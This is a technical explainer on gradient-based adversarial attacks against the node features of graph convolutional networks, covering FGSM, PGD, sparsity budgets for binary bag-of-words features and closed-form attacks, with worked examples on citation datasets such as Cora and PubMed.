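# Fast gradient sign attacks on the node features of graph neural networks, their sparsity budgets and their embedding-level evaluation

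## Graphs, node features and graph convolutional networks

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about items, such as bank customers, social network users or documents, from a description of each item and a record of which items are linked. An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to a model's input that makes its predictions wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks, moves every number in the input up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the model's error. On a graph, FGSM can change the node features, which are the numbers that describe each item. In most of the graphs researchers use to test such attacks, these numbers represent a text, so an attack can succeed even if nobody has written a text that would produce the changed numbers.

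### A citation network as two matrices

In a citation network, the usual example in the field, each node is a scientific paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. For N papers, the model receives two matrices. The adjacency matrix A is N × N, with a 1 in row i and column j if papers i and j share an edge and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per paper and one column per feature, so row i is the node feature vector of paper i (also called its input embedding, or simply its embedding).

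Some of the papers come with a label, such as "neural networks" or "genetic algorithms". Node classification is the task of predicting the labels of the others. Labels can be scarce. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN) in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. On a collection of 2,708 papers in seven classes, they trained it with only 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 labels for about 5% of the papers. The network also used the feature vectors of all the papers, labelled or not, and all the citations between them.

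*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2023) defines a text-attributed graph as a set of nodes, an adjacency matrix and one text per node. The definition does not include the feature matrix X, so someone has to choose an encoder, a procedure that turns the text of node i into row i of X. Two encoders can give the same graph feature matrices that share only their number of rows.

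### Two ways to encode a text

The older encoder, the bag of words, produces a vector with one entry for each word in a fixed vocabulary. The entry is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if not. With the vocabulary *neural, network, genetic, protein, policy, reward*, the abstract "A neural network that learns a policy from reward" becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The vector doesn't record word order or repetition, and any other text with the same four vocabulary words gets the same vector. Real vocabularies are longer. NetSet, a catalogue of network datasets, lists 1,433 words for the citation graph Cora and 49,216 word uses across its 2,708 papers, so the average paper has about 18 ones and more than 1,400 zeros.

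A language model can instead produce a dense vector, in which nearly every entry is nonzero. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (Ni, Qu et al., 2021) introduced GTR, an encoder of this kind built from the language model T5. GTR computes a vector for each piece of the text and averages these vectors, which gives 768 numbers whatever the length of the text. The abstract above might become (0.041, −0.017, 0.008, …), where the values are invented for illustration. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu et al., 2024), a study of attacks on text-attributed graphs, used GTR vectors of Euclidean length 1, so the squares of the 768 entries add up to 1 and a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.036.

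A GTR vector represents a text's meaning through its overall direction, and its individual columns don't stand for words. Ni and colleagues trained the encoder so that the vectors for a question and a passage that answers it point in similar directions, even when the two texts share few words. An attacker can only flip a binary entry between 0 and 1, but can arithmetically change a dense entry, such as one in a GTR vector, by any amount.

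### What a graph convolutional network computes

The two-layer GCN of Kipf and Welling is a single formula:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁)

Z has one row per paper and one column per class, and each row holds the predicted probabilities for that paper. W₀ and W₁ are the learned weights. Â is the normalised adjacency matrix,

Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and D̃ is a diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of A + I. Adding I gives every paper a link to itself, so that its own features stay in the mixture. If dᵢ is the number of neighbours of paper i plus one, then the entry of Â for papers i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) when they share an edge or are the same paper, and 0 otherwise. A paper with hundreds of links therefore counts for less with each of its neighbours. The scaling also has a numerical purpose: Kipf and Welling adopted it because a simpler version could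 make the numbers explode or vanish when several layers followed one another.

The product X W₀ turns each feature vector into a shorter list of numbers. For a bag-of-words vector, this adds up the rows of W₀ for the words present. (Kipf and Welling rescaled each feature vector beforehand, so in their network the ones became fractions.) Multiplying by Â then replaces each paper's list with a weighted mixture of its own list and those of its neighbours, and ReLU sets every negative number to 0, which gives the paper's hidden representation. The second layer mixes and weights the hidden representations in the same way, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label of a training paper a low probability.

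Because mixing happens twice, a paper's features can affect predictions two links away. Suppose there are only three papers, with the second linked to the other two. Counting self-links, the values of d are 2, 3 and 2. The first and third papers share no edge, so their entry in Â is 0. But the first layer adds the first paper's features to the second's hidden representation with weight 1/√6, and the second layer passes that mixture to the third paper, again with weight 1/√6. Without ReLU and the learned weights, the third paper ends up with 0.42 of its own features, 0.34 of the second paper's and 0.17 of the first's. These do not add up to 1 because each layer computes a weighted sum, not an average. An attacker who edits the first paper can therefore shift the prediction for the third without changing the third paper or its only link. ReLU can block some of this influence, since a hidden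 value that is negative both before and after the edit becomes 0 both times.

Each layer extends a node's reach by one link, so the reach is three links in the three-layer GCNs that Lei and colleagues attacked. In ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph described below, the average paper has almost 14 neighbours, so even two links can lead to hundreds of other papers.

This mixing also makes GCNs more accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which a two-layer network that ignored the edges classified 56% of papers correctly, while a two-layer GCN classified 80% correctly. In *Open Graph Benchmark*, Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap on ogbn-arxiv, with 55.5% accuracy for a network without the graph and 71.7% for a GCN. A defender could remove the influence of neighbours by dropping all the edges, but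 with features like these, accuracy would fall sharply.

### When, where and with what knowledge an attacker acts

In the general formulation by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, the attacker replaces A and X with altered versions A′ and X′ to maximize the model's loss on a set of target nodes, subject to a limit on how much may change. This limit is often on the number of altered entries in both matrices. The targets may be a few chosen nodes (a targeted attack) or the whole test set (an untargeted attack).

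An evasion attack changes the data given to a model that has finished training, leaving its weights unchanged. A poisoning attack alters the training graph, so the model learns the wrong weights. The two are easy to confuse with a GCN because, in Kipf and Welling's set-up, the test papers are already in the graph during training. Lei and colleagues' attack is evasion, because their defender had already trained on a clean graph without the test papers when the attack took place.

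Graph modification adds or deletes edges between existing nodes or changes their features. Graph injection adds new nodes and leaves the existing nodes' features and the edges between them unchanged. X gains one row per injected node, and A gains matching rows and columns that record the new edges. Lei and colleagues consider injection more realistic, arguing that anyone can add a document to a public collection but few people can rewrite somebody else's. This seems right for citation networks but is less clear for social networks, where a malicious user can edit their own profile, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. Injection can also change a graph substantially. On Cora, Lei and colleagues allowed 60 invented papers, only 2.2% of the nodes, but with up to 20 links each these could add 1,200 edges, almost 23% of the number already in the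 graph.

Computing gradients for an attack such as FGSM requires the model's weights, so how much the attacker knows matters a great deal. A white-box attacker has the weights, the training data and the labels. A black-box attacker, as Jin and colleagues define it, has neither the weights nor the training labels, but can see A and X and can query the model for its outputs. Gray-box access lies between the two, for instance when the attacker has the training labels but not the weights. An attacker without the weights usually trains a substitute model, the surrogate, on the available data, computes gradients on it, and uses the resulting changes against the victim, the model that the defender runs. This works only to the extent that the same changes cause errors in both models. Wu and colleagues treat such transfer as well established for models of similar design that share their training data,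 but a defender may choose a different design. Lei and colleagues' attacker had the graph and the training labels but no access to the victim, which is gray-box by Jin and colleagues' definition.

### The four datasets

Much of the evidence on feature attacks comes from Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, three small citation graphs. A fourth, ogbn-arxiv, is much larger and covers computer-science papers on the arXiv preprint server. The sizes below come from Kipf and Welling for the first three graphs and from Hu and colleagues for the fourth.

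| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Ready-made feature vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 entries, bag of words |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 entries, bag of words |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 entries, word weights |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 entries, averaged word vectors |

Cora's classes are topics within machine learning, such as reinforcement learning and rule learning. CiteSeer's are broader fields of computer science, such as databases and human–computer interaction. PubMed's three classes all concern diabetes. *LLM-Powered Text-Attributed Graph Anomaly Detection via Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) lists them as experimental studies, type 1 and type 2. The classes in ogbn-arxiv are the subject areas that authors and arXiv's moderators assign to papers.

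The counts vary slightly between studies. *GraphText* (2023) gives Cora 5,278 edges, presumably because it counts two papers that cite each other as one pair, and Lei and colleagues' version of CiteSeer, for which they had the texts, has 3,186 papers. More seriously, the PubMed vectors are not binary. Kipf and Welling describe all three small datasets as bags of words, but *Bridging Large Language Models and Graph Structure Learning Models* (2024) lists PubMed's features as TF-IDF weights, which rise with the frequency of a word in the text and fall with the number of texts that contain it. Such a matrix must be converted to binary before an attack that flips bits can be applied to it.

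The small graphs have other faults. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020 audit which found that 42% of the nodes in Cora leak information between features and labels and 1% are duplicates. In CiteSeer, the figures were 62% and 5%. They add that different graph neural networks perform statistically almost the same on these datasets. A drop of a point or two under attack on Cora is therefore weak evidence about larger graphs, though this caution does not apply to the big drops reported in the attack literature.

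All four are text-attributed graphs, where each node has a title and an abstract, but for years most researchers downloaded X and never handled the texts. In *Harnessing Explanations*, He, Bresson and colleagues (2023) noted that common repositories, including two popular software libraries for graph learning, lacked the raw text of Cora and PubMed, so they collected and released it. Chen and colleagues also assembled a text version of Cora, with the same number of papers as the original. *TAGLAS* (2024), a later collection of such datasets, includes that version with a new split into training and test papers, because a mapping from the old dataset to the new one was hard to obtain. Someone who has an adversarial row for the old Cora matrix may therefore be unable to find even the original abstract of the paper the row describes.

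Lei and colleagues built new features from the texts that Chen and colleagues had gathered, using a bag of words over 500 frequent words and GTR vectors. "Cora" can therefore mean a matrix with 1,433 columns, 500 columns, or 768 columns of continuous numbers, and attack results on one do not automatically hold for the others.

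## The gradient-sign step on continuous node features

### Why the step uses only signs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM for images, but the derivation does not depend on what the input describes. Let x be an input of n numbers and J(x) the model's loss. The gradient g consists of n slopes, where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as xᵢ increases. For a small change η, the loss is roughly linear:

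J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Suppose the attacker may move each number by at most ε. This limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own, adding ε where the slope is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The best change is therefore

η = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). A steep slope contributes more to this total than a shallow one, but both numbers move by the same amount.

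If the slopes have an average magnitude of m, the total is εmn. It grows with the number of inputs, n, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this accumulation, rather than the extreme nonlinearity proposed in earlier explanations, is the main reason small changes fool neural networks. For logistic regression, a linear model, the sign step is exactly the worst change within the limit. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and when they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

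For images, pixel precision also helps set the size of ε. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier should ignore changes below that size. Node feature vectors have no comparable threshold, and a small ε can still change the whole vector a lot. With ε = 0.036, the size of a typical entry in a GTR vector, an FGSM step on all 768 entries has length 0.036 × √768, or about 1, which is the length of the vector itself.

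### Other limits, and repeated steps

The sign comes from the limit on each coordinate, which is called the L∞ limit. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of η instead. The best change then points along the gradient itself, η = εg/‖g‖₂, and steep slopes get larger moves. (The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as "Fast Gradient L2".) An L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes, and the attacker does best to spend all of it on the coordinate with the steepest slope. For g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the three answers are:

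| Limit | Best change | Rise in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞: each coordinate moves by at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.100 |
| L2: Euclidean length at most 0.1 | (0.088, −0.044, 0.015) | 0.068 |
| L1: absolute changes sum to at most 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.060 |

The L∞ attack looks strongest here partly because its budget is larger. Its change has a Euclidean length of 0.17, which is √n times the L2 limit for the same ε, where n is the number of coordinates.

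Real networks are only roughly linear, so the slopes change as the input moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated FGSM as a single step of a longer search, projected gradient descent (PGD):

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(g(xᵏ)))

Each round takes a step of size α and recomputes the gradient at the new point. The projection Π returns the input to the allowed region. Under an L∞ limit it clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value, and under an L2 limit it scales down any change that exceeds the limit. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from image classifiers and may not carry over to graphs. On a model whose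 score is linear in its input, PGD under an L∞ limit ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient is constant. Any advantage PGD has over FGSM on a GCN must therefore come from the model's nonlinear parts.

### The feature gradient of a GCN

Without ReLU, the two-layer GCN computes the class scores Â²XW, where W = W₀W₁ has one column of weights per class. Suppose the attacker wants paper t, whose correct class is c, to receive the class c′. The margin is the score of c′ at t minus the score of c, and the attack succeeds once the margin is positive. Let d be column c′ of W minus column c. This class-weight difference has one entry per feature (with a subscript, dᵢ is still the number of neighbours of paper i plus one). If xⱼ is the feature vector of paper j, then

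margin = Σⱼ [Â²]ₜⱼ (xⱼ · d),

and the gradient of the margin with respect to xⱼ is

[Â²]ₜⱼ d.

The first factor is a single number from the graph, and the second is a vector from the learned weights. The entries of Â² are positive for papers within two links of t and zero for all others. Multiplying d by a positive number doesn't change its signs, so FGSM adds the same vector, ε · sign(d), to every paper in range. Taking the sign discards the distance from the target, so a paper two links away moves as far as the target itself, although its move has less effect.

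In the three-paper path 1–2–3 from the previous section, let paper 1 be the target. The first row of Â² is then (0.417, 0.340, 0.167). Let d = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.1. FGSM adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) to the features of each paper it may change, and the dot product of this vector with d is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.1. Changing all three papers raises the margin by 0.1 × (0.417 + 0.340 + 0.167) = 0.092. Changing only paper 2 raises it by 0.034, and changing only paper 3, which has no direct link to the target, raises it by 0.017. If the margin starts at −0.05, the attack succeeds when it changes all three papers but fails when it changes only paper 2 or only paper 3.

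If the attacker uses the cross-entropy loss, the network's current probabilities determine the vector that replaces d, but the vector is still the same for every paper in range. If the attacker has many targets, each contributes its own vector with its own graph weights, so two papers that influence different targets can receive different signs. ReLU can also cause signs to differ between papers, even with one target. Each paper on the way to t passes on only its active hidden units, so changes that travel by different routes are multiplied by different weights.

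### How much change is enough

Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, applied PGD to node features and left the links unchanged, reasoning that social media users control what they post but not the platform's record of links. They used Cora, CiteSeer and a graph they built from the short texts of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. To build it, they encoded each text as a vector of 768 numbers with the language model BERT and linked texts whose vectors pointed in similar directions. They attacked a three-layer GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The attacker knew the models' weights and changed only the features of the nodes with the most links.

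With ε = 0.1, test accuracy under attack depended heavily on the norm:

| Dataset | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.5% | 83.3% | 30.3% |
| Cora | 77.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

This order is expected, because in 768 dimensions the L∞ limit allows a change about 28 times as long as the L2 limit does. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues also weakens the L1 attack. It moves all coordinates by equal amounts and then shrinks the change to fit the limit, so it spreads a total of 0.1 over hundreds of entries, whereas the best L1 attack would put it all on one.

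Xu and colleagues also varied ε under the L2 limit. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell from 98.5% without an attack to 83.3% at ε = 0.1, 62.1% at 0.2 and 30.3% from 0.6 onwards. On Cora, it fell from 92.0% to 76.1% at 0.1, then stayed at 31.9% from 0.2 to 1.0. But their comparison of norms gives 1.0% for Cora under L2 at ε = 0.1, which should be the same experiment. The losses for Cora also differ, at 12.7 and 0.77, while the HellaSwag figures match. They do not explain the discrepancy or name the network under attack in either table, so it is unclear whether a small L2 change lowers accuracy on Cora moderately or almost to zero.

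Other figures may be unreliable too. In the table of clean accuracies, the row for the GCN on Cora is identical to the row for the GAT on HellaSwag, which looks like a copying error. The HellaSwag accuracies under PGD are all multiples of 1/66, so the test set may have held only 66 texts, each worth 1.5 percentage points. The plateau on Cora, which Xu and colleagues read as a sign of inherent robustness, could also come from a network that assigned every paper to the same class. Such a network would explain why the loss stayed at 1.86 while ε rose fivefold, and why a GCN on poisoned Cora data also scored exactly 31.9%.

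They conclude that attacks at decision time do more damage than poisoning, though not under all conditions. On HellaSwag, for example, poisoning the data by moving the embeddings towards their common mean reduced the GCN's accuracy to 28.2% and the GAT's to 14.5%, both below the lowest accuracy under PGD.

### Which nodes to change

The graph factor [Â²]ₜⱼ predicts which papers give an attacker the most influence over a target, and experiments partly support this. In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) let the attacker change only the features of one node, drawn at random from those within reach of the target. Their method resembles PGD but follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. After each of up to 20 steps, it clips every entry's change to a maximum size and resets all but the largest changes to zero.

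Two of their datasets had continuous features. On PubMed, the attack lowered a two-layer GCN's accuracy from 78.5% to 74.3%. On a graph of Twitter users, where the task was to detect hateful accounts, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.5%. The damage grew when the attacker could instead use whichever neighbour of the target had the fewest links, with accuracy falling to 66.0% on PubMed and 55.8% on Twitter. Finkelshtein and colleagues chose this rule by intuition, but it also follows from the formula. If papers t and j share an edge but no neighbours, then

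[Â²]ₜⱼ = (1/dₜ + 1/dⱼ) / √(dₜdⱼ),

which shrinks as dⱼ grows. A neighbour with few links has more influence on the target than a well-connected one.

The margin formula sums over papers, which also suggests that the effects of several attackers should add up. On PubMed, accuracy fell from 74.3% with one random attacker to 69.9% with two and 59.7% with five, or about four points per extra attacker. In eight-layer networks, the attack weakened with the attacker's distance from the target, levelling off at four links.

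The size of these changes is less certain. The main text gives the largest change to an entry as 0.1 for both continuous datasets, but the appendix gives 0.04 for PubMed and 0.01 for Twitter. The average nonzero entry in PubMed is 0.04, so the largest change there may have been equal to that average or two and a half times as large.

The Twitter dataset supplied averages of word vectors as node features, so Finkelshtein and colleagues went back to the original posts, described each user by the frequencies of 10,000 words, and computed gradients with respect to those frequencies. They argued that changing a few entries of an averaged vector may fool the model but is unrealistic, because no edit to the text would produce the altered vector.

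An attacker who wants errors across the whole graph has to choose nodes differently. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, let the attacker change 1% of the nodes but excluded the best-connected 10% or 30%. They described the network's mixing as a random walk with transition matrix M, in which a walker at paper i stays there or moves to one of its neighbours, each with probability 1/dᵢ. They kept ReLU and assumed that every route through the hidden units is active with the same probability. The gradient of paper j's scores with respect to paper i's features is then, on average, a fixed product of weights times [Mᴸ]ⱼᵢ, where L is the number of layers, so it splits into a graph factor and a weight factor as above.

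They also assumed that the classes have the same distribution at every node. The expected rise in the total loss from attacking paper i is then proportional to the sum of column i of Mᴸ. On the three-paper path with two layers, the column sums are 0.86, 1.28 and 0.86, so the attacker should pick the middle paper. An attacker interested only in paper 1 would do best to change that paper.

Ma and colleagues applied the same FGSM step, limited to a few features, to every chosen node. They averaged the loss gradient over all nodes, kept the 2% of features with the largest averages, and moved those features by a fixed amount according to the signs of their averages. At the strength used in the main experiments, the attack shifted 28 features by 1 in each attacked Cora paper, although an average Cora paper contains only about 18 vocabulary words.

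With the 10% threshold, the best choice of nodes reduced a two-layer GCN's accuracy from 85.6% to 78.2% on Cora and from 85.7% to 77.3% on PubMed. Applying the shared change to random nodes reduced accuracy to 81.3% and 82.0%, so much of the drop did not depend on which nodes were chosen. The choice of nodes mattered more for JK-Net, a seven-layer design that combines the outputs of its layers. On Cora, the accuracy of one version fell from 86.2% to 68.8% with random nodes and to 52.7% with the best choice.

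In a separate test on CiteSeer, Ma and colleagues increased the size of the shared change. The loss kept rising almost linearly, as the linear approximation predicts, but accuracy soon stopped falling, because pushing a misclassified paper further into the wrong class raises the loss without adding an error. Ma and colleagues therefore modified their selection rule to skip the neighbours of nodes already chosen and to ignore targets that those nodes had probably flipped. For large changes, this version lowered accuracy most, even though it raised the loss least. FGSM maximises the loss, but a larger loss after an attack on many papers does not necessarily mean more errors.

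Ma and colleagues called their setting black-box, although they took the signs of the features from model gradients as a stand-in for an attacker's knowledge of the subject. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) followed the black-box restriction more closely by computing the shared vector from 20 separately trained GCNs. *GAIM* (2024) replaced the shared vector with a different change for each attacked node. This can help when different nodes influence papers of different classes, but it would gain nothing in a linear network with one target.

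### The separation principle

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) solves the whole-graph problem in closed form for a simplified network. The attacker chooses a matrix of feature changes, ΔX, to shift the class scores of every paper in the graph at once. The network has no ReLU, so the shift is ÂᴸΔXW, and the sum of the squared changes can be at most γ. On binary features, each flip adds 1 to that sum, so this constraint relaxes a limit of γ flips to allow continuous changes.

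They measure the shift by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. For Âᴸ it is always 1, and for ΔX it is at most √γ, so the shift cannot exceed √γ times the norm of W. One choice reaches this ceiling:

ΔX = √γ · v wᵀ

Here v has one entry per paper, proportional to √dᵢ, and w is the direction in feature space that W amplifies most. Both have length 1. Every paper moves in the same direction, and papers with more links move further. v depends only on the graph and w only on the weights. Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle and the resulting attack SepAttack. The split in Ma and colleagues' work was an earlier form of the principle that held only on average.

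For a single target t, Mafi and colleagues derive a second version, in which v is proportional to column t of Âᴸ and w to the class-weight difference d. For two layers, this is the gradient derived above scaled to a fixed length, whereas FGSM keeps only the gradient's signs. On the three-paper path, the FGSM change to all papers has a total Euclidean length of 0.3 and raises the margin by 0.092. A SepAttack change of the same length raises it by 0.115, because it concentrates on the target and on the features with the largest weights. It changes one entry by 0.196, almost twice FGSM's limit. FGSM is the best attack when the change to each entry is limited, and SepAttack is the best when the total length is limited.

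SepAttack does not need to compute gradients because a linear network's gradient can be read directly from its weights. The attacker must still know those weights, so Mafi and colleagues class the attack as white-box.

The proof holds for the simplified network. Mafi and colleagues also claim that its optimum is an upper bound on the damage to the original network, because ReLU never enlarges a difference. That is true of a single ReLU, but the bound can fail in a network with two layers. For example, a network on one node with one feature x can have two hidden units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. The output is |x|, so flipping x from 0 to 1 changes it by 1. Without ReLU, the two units cancel and the output is always 0, so the claimed bound is 0. The closed form is therefore a well-motivated guess for a real GCN, with no guarantee about the worst case.

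Mafi and colleagues compared SepAttack with a single gradient step under an L2 limit and with 40 steps of PGD, using two-layer GCNs with ReLU. The L2 norm of the change, measured over the whole feature matrix, was 10. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points. Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, has continuous features.

| Graph | Clean accuracy | SepAttack | One L2 step | PGD, 40 steps |
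|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6% | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| CiteSeer | 74.6% | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | 85.5% | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | 86.1% | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

PGD did more damage than SepAttack on all four graphs, by 6 to 20 points, and even the single gradient step beat SepAttack on two of them. SepAttack's advantage is speed. On Cora, its single-target version took about 5 milliseconds per paper, against 352 for Nettack, a 2018 attack that picks its changes one at a time on a linear surrogate. With five flipped words per paper, SepAttack also succeeded more often, in 23.0% of cases against 19.5%, or 46 successes against 39 across 40 targets and five training runs. The gap was wider on CiteSeer, at 19.5% to 10.5%. However, Mafi and colleagues list Nettack as a gray-box attack, so it had less information.

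In their ablation on Cora-ML, the GCN lost 11 points when the papers moved along w by random amounts, some forwards and some backwards, and 57 points under the full attack. When every paper moved along w by the same amount, the loss was within 3 to 10 points of the full attack's on the graphs tested. The square-root-of-degree rule therefore adds fairly little. Most of the gain comes from moving all papers the same way, so that their changes reinforce one another when the network mixes neighbours. FGSM against a single target does this too, since it gives every paper in range the same signs.

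On the two continuous graphs, changes computed on the GCN damaged four other architectures about as much as the GCN itself. Mafi and colleagues attribute this to a direction w that the architectures share. PGD and the single gradient step transferred about as well, so the closed form has no advantage in transfer on these graphs. On Cora and CiteSeer, which have binary features, SepAttack kept only 20% to 73% of its effect when transferred, and both gradient attacks transferred better.

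SepAttack did do more damage than the gradient attacks on three small graphs of university web pages, where linked pages usually belong to different classes. The GCN's average error rate was 6.5 to 11.9 points higher under SepAttack than under the better gradient attack. But the GCN misclassified between 38% and 60% of the pages even without an attack. Mafi and colleagues also report that the normalised adjacency matrices of these graphs have a largest eigenvalue of about 2.2 to 2.3, while their proof requires it to be exactly 1. The matrices in this experiment must therefore differ from those in the theorem, so the theorem cannot explain the result.

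The closed form also allows a defence that needs little compute, because training can include the attack without a search at every step. Mafi and colleagues trained GCNs to keep their outputs stable when the features move along w in either direction. Accuracy under SepAttack rose from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on CiteSeer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. They did not test the defended networks against attacks in other directions. The 16.0% figure for the undefended GCN on Cora is also puzzling, because an undefended GCN kept 65.4% accuracy there under the same attack and budget in the ablation. The two experiments used different training and test splits, but that hardly seems enough to explain a 49-point gap.

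## Gradient attacks on binary node features

Each entry of a binary bag-of-words vector is 1 if a word is in the text and 0 if it is absent, so ε, which sets the strength of FGSM on continuous features, is no longer a useful limit. The attacker can change no entries if ε is below 1 and every entry if it is 1 or more. Rounding does not help, because moving every entry by 0.1 and then rounding to the nearest whole number gives back the original vector. At ε = 1, with the result clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the sign step adds every absent word whose gradient is positive and deletes every present word whose gradient is negative. On Cora, if about half the gradients were positive, this would add about 700 words to a paper that has 18.

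A workable limit for binary features is a maximum number of changed entries. The attacker then has to choose which entries to change.

### The gain of a flip

Flipping entry i changes xᵢ by 1 − 2xᵢ, which is +1 for an absent word and −1 for a present one. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to xᵢ, the linear approximation predicts that the flip raises the loss by

gainᵢ = gᵢ(1 − 2xᵢ).

The predicted rise from several flips is the sum of their gains. An attacker limited to k flips therefore maximizes the predicted rise by flipping the k entries with the largest gains, leaving out any whose gain is negative.

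Take the six-word vocabulary and the abstract from the first section, "A neural network that learns a policy from reward", with invented slopes:

| Word | In the text | Slope g | Gain of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| network | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| genetic | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| protein | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| policy | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| reward | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With two flips, the attacker deletes "neural" and adds "genetic", for a predicted rise of 0.7 in the loss. "Reward" has the steepest slope, but it is already in the text, so the attacker could only delete it, which would lower the loss by 0.5.

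This rule comes from the L1 version of the gradient attack, since the number of flips in a binary vector equals the sum of the absolute changes. But each binary coordinate can change by at most 1, so the attacker flips the best coordinate, then the next best.

On a graph, the influence of each paper on the target enters the gain as well. In the linear two-layer network of the previous section, flipping word i of paper j raises the margin of target t by

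[Â²]ₜⱼ dᵢ(1 − 2xⱼᵢ).

The attack depends on whether the cap limits the total number of flips or the number per paper. On the three-paper path, suppose paper 1 is the target and dᵢ = 0.6 for some absent word. Adding the word to paper 1, 2 or 3 raises the margin by 0.25, 0.20 or 0.10 respectively. An attacker with two flips in total adds the word to papers 1 and 2, while an attacker with one flip per paper adds it to all three.

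Rescaled features need a small correction. Kipf and Welling divide each row by its sum, so in a paper with s words every 1 becomes 1/s, and adding a word reduces the weight of the others. If m is the average of d over the words present, adding word i changes the paper's contribution to the margin by a multiple of (dᵢ − m)/(s + 1), and deleting it by the same multiple of (m − dᵢ)/(s − 1). Deleting a word that mildly favours the wrong class can therefore help the attacker, as long as the paper's other words favour that class more on average. The gradient accounts for m only if it is taken with respect to the features before rescaling.

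### Where the slope misleads

On continuous features, an attacker can shrink ε until the linear approximation is good. A binary flip always has size 1, so the attacker has to estimate its full effect from the slope at the starting value. This is harmless in a linear network, but with ReLU the estimate can be badly wrong, as Wu and colleagues showed with f(x) = ReLU(x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises f by 1, but the slope that software computes at x = 0 is 0, so a gradient attack would rank this flip as worthless. The same thing happens in a GCN at every hidden unit that is inactive on the current input and that a new word would activate.

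Their remedy borrows integrated gradients, a method for attributing a network's output to its inputs. Instead of one slope, it averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1)

In practice, the attacker computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages the results. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 at all ten points from 0.1 to 1, so the average equals the true change.

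To score deletions, Wu and colleagues use an all-zero feature matrix as the baseline and move from it towards the real one. For additions, the baseline is an all-one matrix, in which every paper contains every word. When F is the loss, they call the method IG-FGSM. The attacker deletes the present words with the most negative scores, since their presence holds the loss down, and adds the absent words with the highest scores. A related method, IG-JSMA, applies the same procedure to the predicted probability of a class instead of the loss. Wu and colleagues increased the number of points along the path for nodes near the decision boundary until the results settled.

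An integrated gradient still doesn't measure the effect of a single flip, because the whole feature matrix changes at once along the path. Suppose that f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ record the presence of two words, and that the text contains neither. Adding either word alone leaves f at 0, and adding both raises it to 1. Halfway along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope with respect to each word jumps from 0 to 1, so each word scores 0.5. These scores divide the joint change equally, but the effect of adding just one word is 0. The all-one baseline also takes the network through inputs in which every paper contains a fraction of the whole vocabulary, which the network never sees in training.

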